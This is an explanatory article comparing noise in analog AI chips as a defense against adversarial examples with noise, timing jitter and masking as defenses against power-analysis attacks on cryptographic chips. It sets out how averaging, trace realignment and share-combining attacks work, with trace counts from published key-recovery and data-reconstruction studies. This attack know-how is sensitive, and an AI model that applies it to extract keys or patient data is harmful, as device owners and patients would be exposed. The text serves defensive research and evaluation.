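# Analog hardware noise as a defense against adversarial examples, and whether averaging defeats it

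## Analog inference, adversarial examples and the averaging of noise

Analog in-memory computing runs neural networks on hardware in which the memory that stores a network's weights also does the arithmetic, using electric currents through the memory cells. This saves the energy that ordinary processors spend moving weights back and forth, but it is less precise, so the same chip given the same picture twice returns slightly different numbers. Engineers mostly treat this variation as a defect, but some researchers see it as a possible defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. An attacker has to find out how the network responds to small changes in the input, and noise makes that response harder to measure.

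Researchers disagree about how well this noise protects a network. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, attacked a network on an IBM chip and concluded that the chip's noise is an effective defense that needs no extra hardware and no change to the usual training. Sceptics can point out that most papers proposing defenses against adversarial examples soon turn out to be wrong, according to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They can also point to cryptographic chips, whose designers used noise to hide a secret key. Differential power analysis, a statistical attack, can still recover the key from many recordings of a chip's power use, because random errors cancel in an average. The dispute is therefore about how many repetitions an attacker needs, who can make them, and how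 easy the network is to fool once the noise has been averaged out.

### How a crossbar multiplies

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying a vector (the inputs to a layer) by a matrix (the layer's weights). An analog chip does this in a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory device at every crossing. Each device stores a number as its conductance, the ease with which it lets current through. The chip applies the inputs as voltages x₁ to xₙ along the rows. By Ohm's law, the device joining row j to column i carries a current of gᵢⱼxⱼ, and by Kirchhoff's current law the currents that meet in a column add up. Antolini, Zavalloni and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing*, write the current in column i as

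zᵢ = gᵢ₁x₁ + gᵢ₂x₂ + … + gᵢₙxₙ

which is one entry of the matrix-vector product. All the columns deliver theirs at the same moment. Take a column with two devices of 10 and 20 microsiemens, and put 0.2 volts on the first row and 0.1 volts on the second: each device passes 2 microamperes, and the column delivers 4.

Weights are often negative but conductances cannot be, so chips usually use at least two devices per weight, one for the positive part and one for the negative, and subtract, as *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2023) explains. Converters at the edges turn digital inputs into voltages and column currents back into digital numbers. Digital circuits do much of the remaining work. Taner Ozcelik, chief executive of the analog chip company Mythic, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that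 the company's analog part is only a matrix multiplier for now, which covers about 95% of the problem.

### Where the noise comes from

Writing an exact conductance into a device is difficult, and the resulting error is called programming noise. If the second device in the example ends up at 21 microsiemens instead of 20, the column delivers 4.1 microamperes at every use. Read noise adds to this error by making the conductance vary around its stored value from one use to the next. *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (Rudge, Dold and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation models in which this variation averages about 2% in phase-change memory and 1% in resistive memory. Amplifiers and other circuits at the end of the column also add random errors.

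Stored values also drift. *AnalogNAS* (2023) gives the usual formula, G(t) = G(t₀)·(t/t₀)^(−ν), where G is the conductance, t₀ a reference time after programming and ν an exponent that varies from device to device. If ν were 0.05, for example, a device would lose about 11% of its conductance between the first minute and the tenth, and about 11% of what remained by the hundredth.

Two further errors are deterministic. Wire resistance reduces the voltage that reaches devices far along a wire, and converters round their outputs. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip in which each converter counts how often a small capacitor fills up. Any charge left over at the end of a counting step is lost unless the circuit preserves it. Rounding can be by far the larger error. In the simulations of *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory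 Accelerators* (2026), the voltage drop caused an error of at most about 4% of a typical output, whereas one step of a 4-bit converter was about half of a typical output.

It matters to an attacker which of these errors change between uses. Lammie and colleagues call read noise and output noise recurrent, since the chip draws them afresh at each multiplication, and programming noise non-recurrent. An attacker can average out only the recurrent noise by repeating an input. Programming noise stays fixed and makes every chip a slightly different network, so engineers cannot just copy trained weights from one piece of hardware to another, as Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. That can hamper an attacker who has only the digital original, because an input built to fool the original may fail on the chip. But an attacker with access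 to the chip can study the fixed error, since it stays the same between uses.

Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of secrets. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Randomness that the system draws at each use qualifies, provided its distribution is public. A single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Programming errors are much closer to this fixed vector than to fresh randomness, although one subtraction would not expose them because they are spread over millions of weights inside the network.

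### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

An adversarial example is usually defined as an altered version x′ of a natural input x, where the model classifies x correctly but misclassifies x′. The distance D(x, x′) must be no greater than a small limit ε. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel, so ε caps how much each pixel's value may change.

The standard way to search for such inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the model's error fastest, according to its gradient. If a step takes the input outside the region that ε allows, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside.

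PGD needs the gradient, so the attacker must know a good deal about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights and any defense around it. A query-only attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the top label, and may be limited to a certain number of queries. Carlini and colleagues insist that evaluation start with the white-box attacker. They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, and note that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against weaker ones, but not the reverse.

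Analog hardware complicates the case of the attacker with the most knowledge. Someone who has the complete file of weights still does not know the exact conductances on a particular chip, and nobody can know the next draw of read noise. This is why researchers are interested in hardware-in-the-loop attacks, in which the attacker uses the target chip itself, or a model of it, while building the input.

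Noise also affects each type of attacker differently. A white-box attacker gets a gradient that points in a slightly different direction each time, and an attacker who sees scores gets scores that fluctuate. Labels are stable for most inputs but start to flip near the boundary between two classes, which is where an attacker who sees only labels has to search.

### The square-root law

Suppose that each reading of some quantity equals its true value plus a random error with standard deviation σ. For n independent readings the variances add, so the sum of the readings has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n gives the mean, whose variance is σ²/n. The standard error of the mean, its typical distance from the true value, is therefore

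σ/√n

and ten times less error costs a hundred times more readings.

The column in the earlier example delivers 4.1 microamperes instead of the intended 4.0 because of a programming error. If each reading also contains fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 microamperes, the mean has a standard error of 0.01 after 64 readings and 0.001 after 6,400. Averaging reduces the noise but leaves the programming error, so the mean settles at 4.1. The designer would consider this a failure, but an attacker needs the 4.1 value because the chip uses that current to classify its inputs.

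The same law applies when the chip returns only labels and the attacker counts how often each one appears. If the chip returns each of two labels about half the time for an input, the attacker needs about 2,500 queries to estimate the proportion to within one percentage point.

Chip designers also average repeated runs to reduce noise. Rudge and colleagues simulated spacecraft networks on analog hardware, running each layer up to 64 times and passing the average to the next layer. For a network that reconstructs the density of an asteroid, with four devices per weight, the loss (a measure of error) fell from about 0.066 with single runs to 0.025 with four repeats and 0.007 with 64, compared with 0.003 on digital hardware. Repeats made little difference for a second network, which steers a spacecraft. Rudge and colleagues averaged between layers, whereas an outsider can average only the final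 outputs, after the noise has passed through every nonlinear step. That average converges to the noisy network's expected output, which may differ from the output of the network without noise.

Ten times the noise helps the defender by forcing an attacker to make a hundred times as many queries. But noise also makes the model less accurate, which leaves little room to increase it. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* reports that, in simulation, an unmodified vision transformer on phase-change memory scored about 44% one day after programming, compared with 82.5% with the paper's proposed correction. At half the noise, the unmodified model came close to its ordinary digital accuracy.

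Averaging works as the formula predicts only if the errors are independent and the measured quantity stays constant, and analog chips don't fully meet either condition. Part of the read noise in phase-change memory is 1/f noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, so readings taken close together share some of their error and the mean converges more slowly than predicted. Drift also changes the quantity being measured, so an attacker who spends a day taking readings is averaging over a network that has changed during that time.

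Finally, the attacker must be able to repeat each measurement often enough to average out the noise. A single measurement may be quick. The chip of Narayanan and colleagues completes a matrix multiplication in 360 nanoseconds, so a million repeats would occupy the array for about a third of a second. But an attack that takes 1,000 steps with 100 readings at each needs 100,000 queries, and making the readings ten times more precise would raise that to 10 million. That number might not matter to someone with the chip on a laboratory bench, but it would matter to a customer of a service that counts and charges for queries.

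### What "lasting" can mean

At a minimum, a lasting defense should still work when the attacker knows about the noise. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attackers who do not adapt to the defense to be of very limited use. An attacker who knows about the noise may be able to use a simulation with similar noise, instead of averaging on the chip, to find inputs that fool the network under most draws of the noise.

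Defending against an attacker who can also repeat queries at will is harder, and whether that matters depends on the setting. Repeated queries help the attacker build the input, but the finished input is run with a new draw of noise. If the attacker gets only one attempt, the input has to work on that draw.

Lammie and colleagues themselves expect the robustness to shrink as devices and circuits improve, and as of late 2026 the field is promoting such improvements. The chip of Narayanan and colleagues, a prototype from IBM and Micron, holds 24 million weights in flash memory. It ran the matrix multiplications of an 11-million-weight network, with software handling every other step. The network correctly classified 95.96% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, compared with 96.39% when run entirely in software. The typical error of the chip's multiplications was 4.1% of the largest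 output, compared with 2.7% for IBM's 2023 phase-change chip. These figures combine the fresh noise with programming errors, voltage drop and rounding, so they do not measure how much of the error an attacker could average away.

Commercial products are less far along. In *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, Peddie (2026) calls EnCharge's EN100 accelerator "pre-volume" because the company has published no shipments, price or benchmarks. EnCharge's chief executive says that precise capacitors have solved the noise problem. A competitor, TetraMem, has completed the design of a chip for up to 64 million 4-bit weights (Peddie, 2026, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*). Large language models have billions of weights, and in *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) found that noise and coarse converters make off-the-shelf models perform worse on analog hardware than they do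 with 4-bit digital weights.

Precision can also rise while the devices stay noisy. A Peking University team's chip for solving matrix equations improved the precision of analog computing from about one part in a hundred to one in ten million, according to 张 (2026), *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Ulmann and colleagues explain that solvers of this kind split each number across several coarse devices and refine the answer in repeated passes. If inference chips adopt the same methods, little of the hardware's own noise will remain to serve as a defense. Lammie and colleagues suggest that designers could then add noise deliberately, with a small loss of accuracy.

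## Added noise and timing jitter as defenses against power analysis

Designers of cryptographic chips used noise as a defense long before anyone proposed it for neural networks. A smart card holds a secret key, but the current it draws depends slightly on the data it is processing, and some of that data depends on the key. One defense, called hiding, makes this leak harder to measure without removing it. *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025) distinguishes hiding in amplitude, which randomizes or smooths the power signal, from hiding in time, which uses random delays and similar methods to misalign the recordings. Attackers have responded to both kinds of hiding by collecting more recordings and processing them better.

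### How differential power analysis works

*Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) described the attack that made hiding necessary. A trace is a recording of a device's power use during an operation. For example, sampling a one-millisecond operation five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points. Some devices leak so much that an attacker can read the sequence of instructions from a single trace. The effect of one bit of data is usually much smaller, and noise often obscures it, so the attacker needs statistics to detect it.

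Their main example is DES, the standard cipher of the time. Each round of DES uses eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, and six bits of the key affect the input to each table. An attacker can try all 64 possible values of those six bits. For each guess, the attacker uses the encrypted messages to calculate what a particular bit inside the chip must have been if the guess is right. The attacker then sorts the traces by whether the calculated bit is one or zero, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other.

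With a wrong guess, the calculated bit matches the real one only about half the time, so the traces are sorted almost at random and the difference between the two groups' averages shrinks towards zero as 1/√m, where m is the number of traces. With the right guess, the groups differ in that bit. Noise and unrelated data still average out, but the difference spikes at each moment when the chip handled the bit. Repeating this for all eight tables gives 48 of the 56 key bits, and the attacker can find the other eight by trying all 256 combinations.

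Averaging is part of the attack from the start because even a chip without countermeasures is noisy. In one measurement by Kocher and colleagues, the value of one bit changed the current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the standard deviation of the current at that moment. In another of their experiments, the spike revealing such a difference was clearly visible with 1,000 traces. They also used power analysis to extract keys from almost 50 different products.

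Messerges, Dabbish and Sloan (1999), in *Investigations of Power Analysis Attacks on Smartcards*, worked out how quickly the spike emerges. If a bit changes the measured voltage by ε, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the chip handles m bits at a time, their formula for the signal-to-noise ratio after N traces is approximately

SNR = ε√N / √(8σ² + (m − 1)ε²)

The last term accounts for the other bits in the same piece of data, which also vary and act as noise. For the smart card tested, ε was 6.5 millivolts, σ was 7.5 millivolts and m was 8, so the formula predicts a ratio of 7.5 after 1,000 traces. The measured ratio was between 7 and 10.

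Messerges and colleagues suggest adding enough noise to bring the ratio down to 0.67, where, for Gaussian noise, half of the noise peaks are higher than the spike. By the same formula, this would take about 108 millivolts of noise, 14 times what the card produced by itself, against an attacker with 1,000 traces. But the ratio also rises with N, the number of traces, so an attacker who collects about 125,000 traces instead of 1,000 gets the original ratio back.

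### Hiding the signal in time

Differential power analysis compares the same moment in many traces, so it works badly if the chip performs a given operation at a different moment in each trace. Designers can insert random delays or dummy instructions, vary the speed of the clock, or shuffle operations whose order does not matter.

Suppose a chip shuffles eight table lookups into a random order. At any given moment, the lookup the attacker cares about takes place in only one trace out of eight, so the difference between the averages is an eighth of its former size. To detect it as clearly as before, the attacker must make the noise in the averages eight times smaller too. By the square-root law, that takes 8² = 64 times as many traces, so an attack that needed 1,000 traces without shuffling needs 64,000 with it.

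An attacker can reduce the number of traces needed by using signal processing to realign them. If the defense is a random delay and the attacker can undo it completely, the attack needs no extra traces. Without realignment, the attacker can still add up the readings from all eight moments within each trace. The sum always contains the lookup, along with eight portions of noise instead of one. If those portions are independent, the standard deviation of the noise grows only by √8, and the attack needs 8 times as many traces instead of 64.

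In 1999, Kocher and colleagues advised great caution with timing defenses because attackers have many ways to compensate for them. They reported that several vulnerable products had passed security reviews in which the reviewers processed the data naively, and recommended that reviewers be able to switch such defenses off during testing.

### What delays and shuffling cost an attacker in practice

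Gamaarachchi and Ganegoda (2018), in *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack*, tested dummy instructions as a defense on a cheap microcontroller running AES. Their program inserted a random number of these instructions, from 0 to N, before the first table lookup. The lookup could then occur at any of N + 1 moments, so the number of traces needed for the attack should grow as (N + 1)². The table compares this prediction, starting from the 50 traces the attack needed without a defense, with the approximate minimum they measured.

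| Maximum inserted instructions | Traces by the (N + 1)² rule | Traces measured | Time for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5 minutes |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 800 | 500 | 30 minutes |
| 7 | 3,200 | 2,000 | 2 hours |
| 15 | 12,800 | 40,000 | 45 hours |

The rule gives the right order of magnitude, although the last attack needed about three times as many traces as it predicts. The prediction was closer for shuffling the 16 table lookups in a round of AES. With shuffling, the number of traces needed should grow as N², which gives 12,800 traces, and the key became visible at about 15,000. The correlation between the traces and the right key fell from about 0.8 to less than 0.04, roughly the sixteenfold reduction that the theory predicts. Shuffling needs no dummy instructions, but AES has only 16 lookups per round to shuffle. A designer can keep adding dummy instructions,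 but they slow the device.

Both defenses depend on good random numbers. Gamaarachchi and Ganegoda warn that an attacker who knows the random sequence can realign the traces. Simple microcontrollers often lack a good source for the seed that starts such a sequence, so the researchers built one from amplified transistor noise.

How well noise protects a device can depend on the device and on where the attacker measures. One of their attacks failed to recover the key from an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist circuit board, after 100,000 traces. When they bent the power pin of the board's processor out of its socket and measured the current there, the attack succeeded with about 2,000. They blamed the noise on a USB interface chip, because an attack on a similar board also failed while that chip was connected, and the traces became clear without it. But when they wired the same kind of chip to their own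 microcontroller as a deliberate defense, it raised the number of traces needed only from 50 to 200, and they could not explain why.

Random delays have a longer record of published evaluations. Clavier, Coron and Dabbous, in *Differential Power Analysis in the Presence of Hardware Countermeasures* (2000), examined ways to attack chips that interrupt their own work at random and have noisy power consumption. Coron and Kizhvatov, in *An Efficient Method for Random Delay Generation in Embedded Software* (2009), proposed a way to choose delays that leaves the attacker less certain about when the sensitive operations happen. A year later, in *Analysis and Improvement of the Random Delay Countermeasure of CHES 2009*, they showed that their method was less secure than they had claimed and published an improved version. Durvaux, Renauld and colleagues, in *Efficient Removal of Random Delays from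 Embedded Software Implementations*, noted that both versions raised security against attackers who cope with misalignment by summing stretches of the trace. They instead removed the delays using hidden Markov models, which infer a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations.

More recent attacks use neural networks to realign the traces. Chiari, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep-Learning Technique to Locate Cryptographic Operations in Side-Channel Traces*, modified a processor so that its hardware inserted up to two, or up to four, random instructions between every two instructions of the program. They trained a network to recognize where an encryption begins, using traces from an identical device whose keys they could choose. It found all 512 encryptions in each test, whereas two older methods found none. After realignment, an ordinary statistical attack recovered the AES key,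 and doubling the maximum delay made almost no difference to the number of encryptions it needed. It took 1,125 encryptions with the shorter delays and 1,220 with the longer ones, or 3,695 and 3,365 when other programs ran between encryptions.

Varying the clock distorts traces more than inserting delays does. *The Impact of Run-Time Variability on Side-Channel Attacks Targeting FPGAs* (2024) found that frequency scaling was the most effective way to desynchronize traces, and that a wider range of frequencies made it more effective. Random voltage changes were less effective because a simple filter could remove their effect. In *Hound*, Galli, Chiari and Zoni (2024) attacked a processor that switched randomly among 760 clock frequencies, on average 41 times during each AES encryption. Their network again located every encryption, and a second network recovered the key from 74 encryptions,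 or from 571 when other programs ran between encryptions.

These figures are low partly because the attacker did most of the work beforehand. Galli and colleagues trained their networks on 262,144 traces and assumed that the attacker could collect them from a copy of the target device. Limiting how many traces anyone can take from the target therefore does little to protect it, because the limit does not apply to the copy. The AES software in these key-recovery tests also had no other protection, and it ran on research boards built for precise measurement. On real products, an attack without prior training on a copy may need millions of traces, according to *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*.

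### What "broken by averaging" means

If a defense makes the signal k times weaker relative to the noise but does not remove it, an attacker who collects k² times as many traces has the same chance of finding the key as before. In this sense averaging breaks every defense that only hides the signal. The defense multiplies the number of traces needed by a finite factor, which the designer can estimate in advance, and anyone who can collect that many gets the key. Realigning or filtering the traces, or measuring at a better point, often makes the factor smaller than k².

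Noise and jitter still stop attackers who cannot collect and process enough measurements. Early researchers claimed no more than this. Kocher and colleagues wrote that noise increases the number of samples needed, "possibly to an infeasibly-large number". Clavier and colleagues said that such protections push the attacker's workload beyond reasonable limits without making attacks infeasible. The reasonable limit depends on the value of the secret and how long the attacker can keep the device, and it changes as equipment and methods improve. Masking takes a different approach by splitting the secret into random shares.

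Noise on the power supply line does not change a cipher's output, so the main limit on adding it is the power it uses. In *High Efficiency Power Side-Channel Attack Immunity using Noise Injection*, Das, Maity and colleagues (2017) studied a circuit that runs AES on an average of about 19 milliamperes and reveals a byte of its key within 1,000 traces. They calculated that keeping the key hidden after 50,000 traces with noise alone would take another 70 milliamperes, an overhead of about 370%. They propose first reducing the signal with a voltage regulator that makes the variations in the supply current 400 times smaller. About 1 milliampere of noise is then enough, and the total power overhead is at least ten times lower than with noise alone.

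The weakened signal still exists, and Das and colleagues stopped at 50,000 traces. Kocher's *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis* describes this as a general problem of testing, because an evaluator can prove that a device is insecure, but evidence that it is secure is always open-ended.

*Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) applies shuffling to the weights of a neural network, using a version of a standard shuffling algorithm that is itself designed to resist side-channel attacks. Without the defense, an attacker recovered weights from a few hundred traces. With it, the attack failed even with 50,000. If the attack needs 200 traces without a defense, the square rule implies that it needs 51,200 with just 16 shuffled positions. Failure at 50,000 is therefore what the rule would predict even for a defense that an attacker could overcome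 by collecting more traces.

Some defenses make the number of traces an attacker needs grow faster than the square rule. *Double Strike* (2026) examines a countermeasure that randomly skips a neural network's less important weights and always processes the important ones. The attack recovered important weights and some of the others, because the chip still leaked traces of a weight while it processed the next one. To recover a less important weight this way, the attacker needs traces in which the chip skipped all k less important weights that come in between. The chip skips each with probability one half, so only one trace in 2ᵏ is useful and the attack needs 2ᵏ times as many. That factor is 8 for k = 3 and 1,024 for k = 10. The important weights, which matter most to the network's accuracy, don't have this protection.

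Specialists still recommend hiding as one layer of defense among several. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025) survey the field in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* and rate voltage noise as the most robust circuit-level protection. The best result they cite for it is a 37-fold increase in the number of measurements an attack needs. By the square rule, that corresponds to a signal about six times weaker relative to the noise. They expect the best protection to come from combining noise with changes to the algorithm and the logic circuits. They also report growing interest in detecting attacks in progress, since many practical attacks take a long time to collect data.

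### Power leakage from analog accelerators

Analog AI chips also leak information through their power use. *ARMOR-IMC* (2026) argues that in-memory computing worsens the leak because the weights stay in one place and the chip repeats the same steps. Power traces from such a chip should line up without the realignment that attacks on jittered ciphers require.

The best-known demonstration concerns the privacy of users' data. In *PowerGAN*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) simulated an analog accelerator with resistive memory, used to detect tumors in brain scans, and tried to reconstruct the scans from its power consumption. Because the weights stay fixed during use, the currents in the network's first layer vary with the scan, so the power data form a blurred picture of it.

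Wang and colleagues then added random noise, up to a standard deviation of 20% of the largest value in the power data. At that level, only the outline of the skull remained visible. To turn the noisy data back into scans, they trained a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They did not average repeated measurements. In the scans they show, the reconstructions at 20% noise still had the tumor and the large structures of the brain in the right places. The images were slightly blurred, and some folds of the cortex were missing or invented.

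Invented folds in the reconstructed scans suggest that the network fills gaps with what brain scans usually look like. It learned this from 3,143 scans, and an attacker without similar data would presumably do worse. But this kind of attack needs only one noisy set of power measurements per scan, because the noise has in effect already averaged out over the many training examples. Preventing an attacker from repeating a patient's scan would therefore not stop it.

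Wang and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to know the neural network on the chip, but they assume that the attacker knows the hardware design, can measure individual blocks of the chip, can hold back each input until the previous one has finished, and can run other scans to collect training data. They added the noise to processed power data, not to raw recordings from a real chip. They judged the results from example images, without measuring numerically how closely these matched the originals. Sanjaya and colleagues take the attack's tolerance of noise as a sign that it is practical, which is a generous reading of a simulation.

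*Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) describes a power attack on resistive-memory accelerators. The attack's simulator accounts for noise and for the speed of the measuring equipment, but as of January 2026 nobody had confirmed the attack on a manufactured chip. The paper calls for testing both attacks and countermeasures on real devices.

The noise in *PowerGAN* also differs from the noise that might protect a network against adversarial examples, because it obscures the attacker's measurement without changing the network's answer. A designer could double it without making the diagnosis less accurate. Doubling an analog accelerator's read noise would make the network less accurate, so designers of these accelerators have less freedom than designers of cryptographic chips to make attacks harder by adding noise.

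## Masking, and why averaging alone does not undo it

Masking and noise injection both use randomness, but masking replaces the secret values inside the chip with random ones, while noise injection leaves them unchanged and only makes them harder to measure. Masking aims to make the leakage independent of the values it protects, according to *Make Shuffling Great Again*. Sanjaya and colleagues accordingly classify masking as a change to the algorithm and noise injection as a change to the circuit.

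### Splitting a bit into shares

To mask a secret bit b, the chip draws a random bit r and works with two shares, r and b XOR r. (XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal.) If b is 0, the shares are equally likely to be (0, 0) or (1, 1). If b is 1, they are equally likely to be (0, 1) or (1, 0). Each share alone is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever b is.

Suppose a 1 draws 40 microamperes more than a 0, about the difference Kocher and colleagues measured. Over many traces, the extra current for either share averages 20 microamperes whether b is 0 or 1. More traces make this average more precise, but b cannot be determined from it.

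With k shares, the chip draws k − 1 random bits and computes the last share as b XOR r₁ XOR … XOR rₖ₋₁. Any k − 1 of the shares look like independent coin flips, so the attacker needs all k. The scheme is dth-order if any combination of d or fewer shares is statistically independent of the secret, which is how *aLEAKator* (2025) describes masking.

The chip also has to compute with the shares without ever recombining them. It can XOR two masked bits by processing their shares separately. Multiplying two masked bits requires multiplying every share of one by every share of the other, so the work grows roughly as the square of the number of shares. Each multiplication also uses more random bits.

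### How shares multiply the noise

The two shares together depend on b, so an attacker can exploit them by combining their leakage within each trace. The attacker subtracts the average from each reading, scales the result so that a share of 1 contributes +1 and a share of 0 contributes −1, and multiplies the two shares' readings. Without noise, the product is +1 if the shares are equal (b = 0) and −1 if they differ (b = 1).

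The attacker can then average these products over many traces, but the products are much noisier than the readings. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the product has a standard deviation of about 100, while the signal is still 1. By the square-root law, reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes about 100 traces for an unmasked bit and 10,000 for two shares. In general, if the noise variance is R times the variance of the signal, an attack on a bit with k shares needs on the order of Rᵏ traces. The table ignores constant factors.

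| Defense | Traces if noise variance is 100 times the signal's | Traces if the noise is twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 100 | 400 |
| Noise and two shares | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Noise and three shares | 1,000,000 | 64,000,000 |

A designer relying on noise alone would have to make it 100 times stronger to force an attacker to collect a million traces. With three shares, the chip's existing noise is enough.

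Chari and colleagues first proved in 1999 that the number of measurements grows exponentially with the number of shares, as Duc, Faust and Standaert, in *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete*, recount. The 1999 result applied to an attack on a single bit and assumed Gaussian noise, whereas Duc and colleagues' version (2015) covers larger values and noise of any shape. Their proof replaces the real attacker with a simpler one, who learns each share exactly with a small probability ε and otherwise learns nothing about it. A trace reveals the secret to this attacker only if all k shares come through, which has probability εᵏ. The chance of success after m traces is then at most

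1 − (1 − εᵏ)ᵐ

To find ε for a real chip, Duc and colleagues use mutual information, the average number of bits that a reading reveals about a share. They also simulate attacks at hundreds of noise levels and conjecture a simpler rule from the results: an attack needs about c/Iᵏ traces, where I is the mutual information for one share and c is a small constant that depends on the desired success rate.

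The proof requires far more noise than the simulations suggest is necessary. For shares of one byte, it applies only if a reading reveals less than about 0.00003 bits. In the simulations, the exponential growth began when the signal's variance fell below roughly a tenth of the noise variance. Duc and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their method of proof, which adds a penalty that grows with the number of values a share can take. *Noisy Leakage Revisited*, by Dziembowski, Faust and Skorski, removed this penalty for the shares of a single stored value. According to a chapter by Béguinot and others, two groups independently proved the conjecture for such values in 2022 up to a constant factor, but that factor is again the number of possible values.

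### Too little noise

Masking can only amplify noise that is already present. If an attacker can read both shares clearly in one trace, XORing them gives the secret, and a third share just adds one more value to read.

*A Decade of Masking Security Proofs* (Masure, 2025) gives a formula for the effect of noise. Here δ measures how far a reading moves the attacker from a blind guess about one share. With k shares, the readings move the attacker at most 2ᵏ⁻¹δᵏ from a blind guess about the secret. For δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.1 without masking, 0.02 with two shares and 0.004 with three. For δ = 0.5, it stays at 0.5 for any number of shares.

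*A Decomposition Approach for Evaluating Security of Masking* (2025) proves that masking always improves security below a threshold, which for XOR masking is exactly 0.5. The guarantee stops there because, if each trace revealed the first bit of every share exactly, the attacker could XOR those bits to get the first bit of the secret, however many shares the designer used.

Even a correct security proof does not guarantee that a device has enough noise. Many proofs use the probing model, in which the attacker sees a limited number of internal values exactly and nothing else, but a real trace contains noisy readings of everything the chip does. In *t-Probing (In-)Security*, Hesse, Feldtkeller and colleagues (2025) needed only a single trace to attack a tenth-order masked implementation of a step in post-quantum cryptography, even though the masking scheme was proven secure in the probing model.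 The proof was valid, but practical security can require much more noise, especially if the shares are not uniformly random.

Adding shares can help the attacker in one respect. In the standard masked multiplication, the chip handles each of the k shares k times, as Duc and colleagues point out. A single trace then contains several readings of the same share, which the attacker can average. The noise therefore has to increase with the number of shares, and Dziembowski and colleagues note that easy attacks exist if it does not. Jahandideh, Mennink and Batina (2026) likewise warn in *Leakage-Diagrams, Importance Sampling, and Composition in the Random Probing Model* that when noise is low, adding shares does not automatically make a complete implementation harder to attack.

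### Shares that leak together

Masking also requires each share to leak independently of the others. Processors easily violate this condition when they overwrite one value with another, because the power they use depends on how many bits change. If b XOR r overwrites r, the stored bit changes exactly when b is 1, so the average current at that moment reveals b and ordinary differential power analysis works again. Duc and colleagues estimate that this problem typically halves the number of shares an attacker has to combine. In hardware, glitches (brief unintended switching) can mix shares in a similar way.

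In another set of simulations, Duc and colleagues gave a two-share scheme a small flaw of this kind and found that it mattered more as the noise increased. Suppose the flaw leaks the secret at a tenth of the strength of an ordinary reading. When the noise variance is 100 times the signal variance, recovering the secret by averaging takes about 10,000 traces, the same as combining the shares. If the noise variance is 100 times greater still, averaging takes a million traces and combining the shares takes 100 million. Extra noise still protects such a device, but the number of traces an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise amplitude, as it does with hiding.

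### Reused randomness

The chip must also draw new random bits for each operation. If it used the same r every time it encrypted a particular message, an attacker could average the readings of each share separately and XOR the two results. In the example, this would take on the order of 100 traces instead of 10,000.

A recent case involved more limited reuse. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller uses masked AES to decrypt its firmware at startup. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi invited researchers to attack the decryption code. Its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reported that nobody had won the $20,000 prize after almost six months. Raspberry Pi then removed the random ordering and timing jitter, hoping that the shares alone would be enough.

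They were not enough. In *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*, Tattikota and Immler (2026) recovered every byte of the key with a median of about 1.1 million traces, which took roughly five hours to record at 59 a second. The code split each byte into three shares but used the same third share for all the bytes of the cipher's internal state, so the shares could not all be independent. Tattikota and Immler think this probably explains some of the leakage, although they did not fully trace the cause.

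The masking made the attack harder. A standard attack recovered only one byte of the key, and the successful one had to combine leakage from two parts of the computation. Tattikota and Immler also modified the circuit board to get cleaner measurements. They expect the attack, with some extra processing, to work on the version with random ordering and jitter, but have not tested this.

### The state of the theory

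Designing a sound scheme remains difficult. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (Kura and Takashima, 2026) describes security proofs for masking as error-prone unless formally verified. *PERSEUS* (Belaïd and Cassiers, 2026) calls rigorously assessing the security of a masked implementation in practice a central challenge.

Theorists have made progress on how much noise masking needs. *A Formal Security Proof of Masking* (Ueno, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for masking to become secure as the number of shares grows. *Bypassing the Random-Probing Model in Masking Security Proofs* (Béguinot, Brian and Masure, 2026) gives the first proof that does not rely on a simplified attacker who learns each value either exactly or not at all. That simplification can mislead designers. The paper describes two masked implementations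 where the one that is more secure against the simplified attacker is less secure against a more realistic attacker with noisy readings.

### Comparing analog noise with masking

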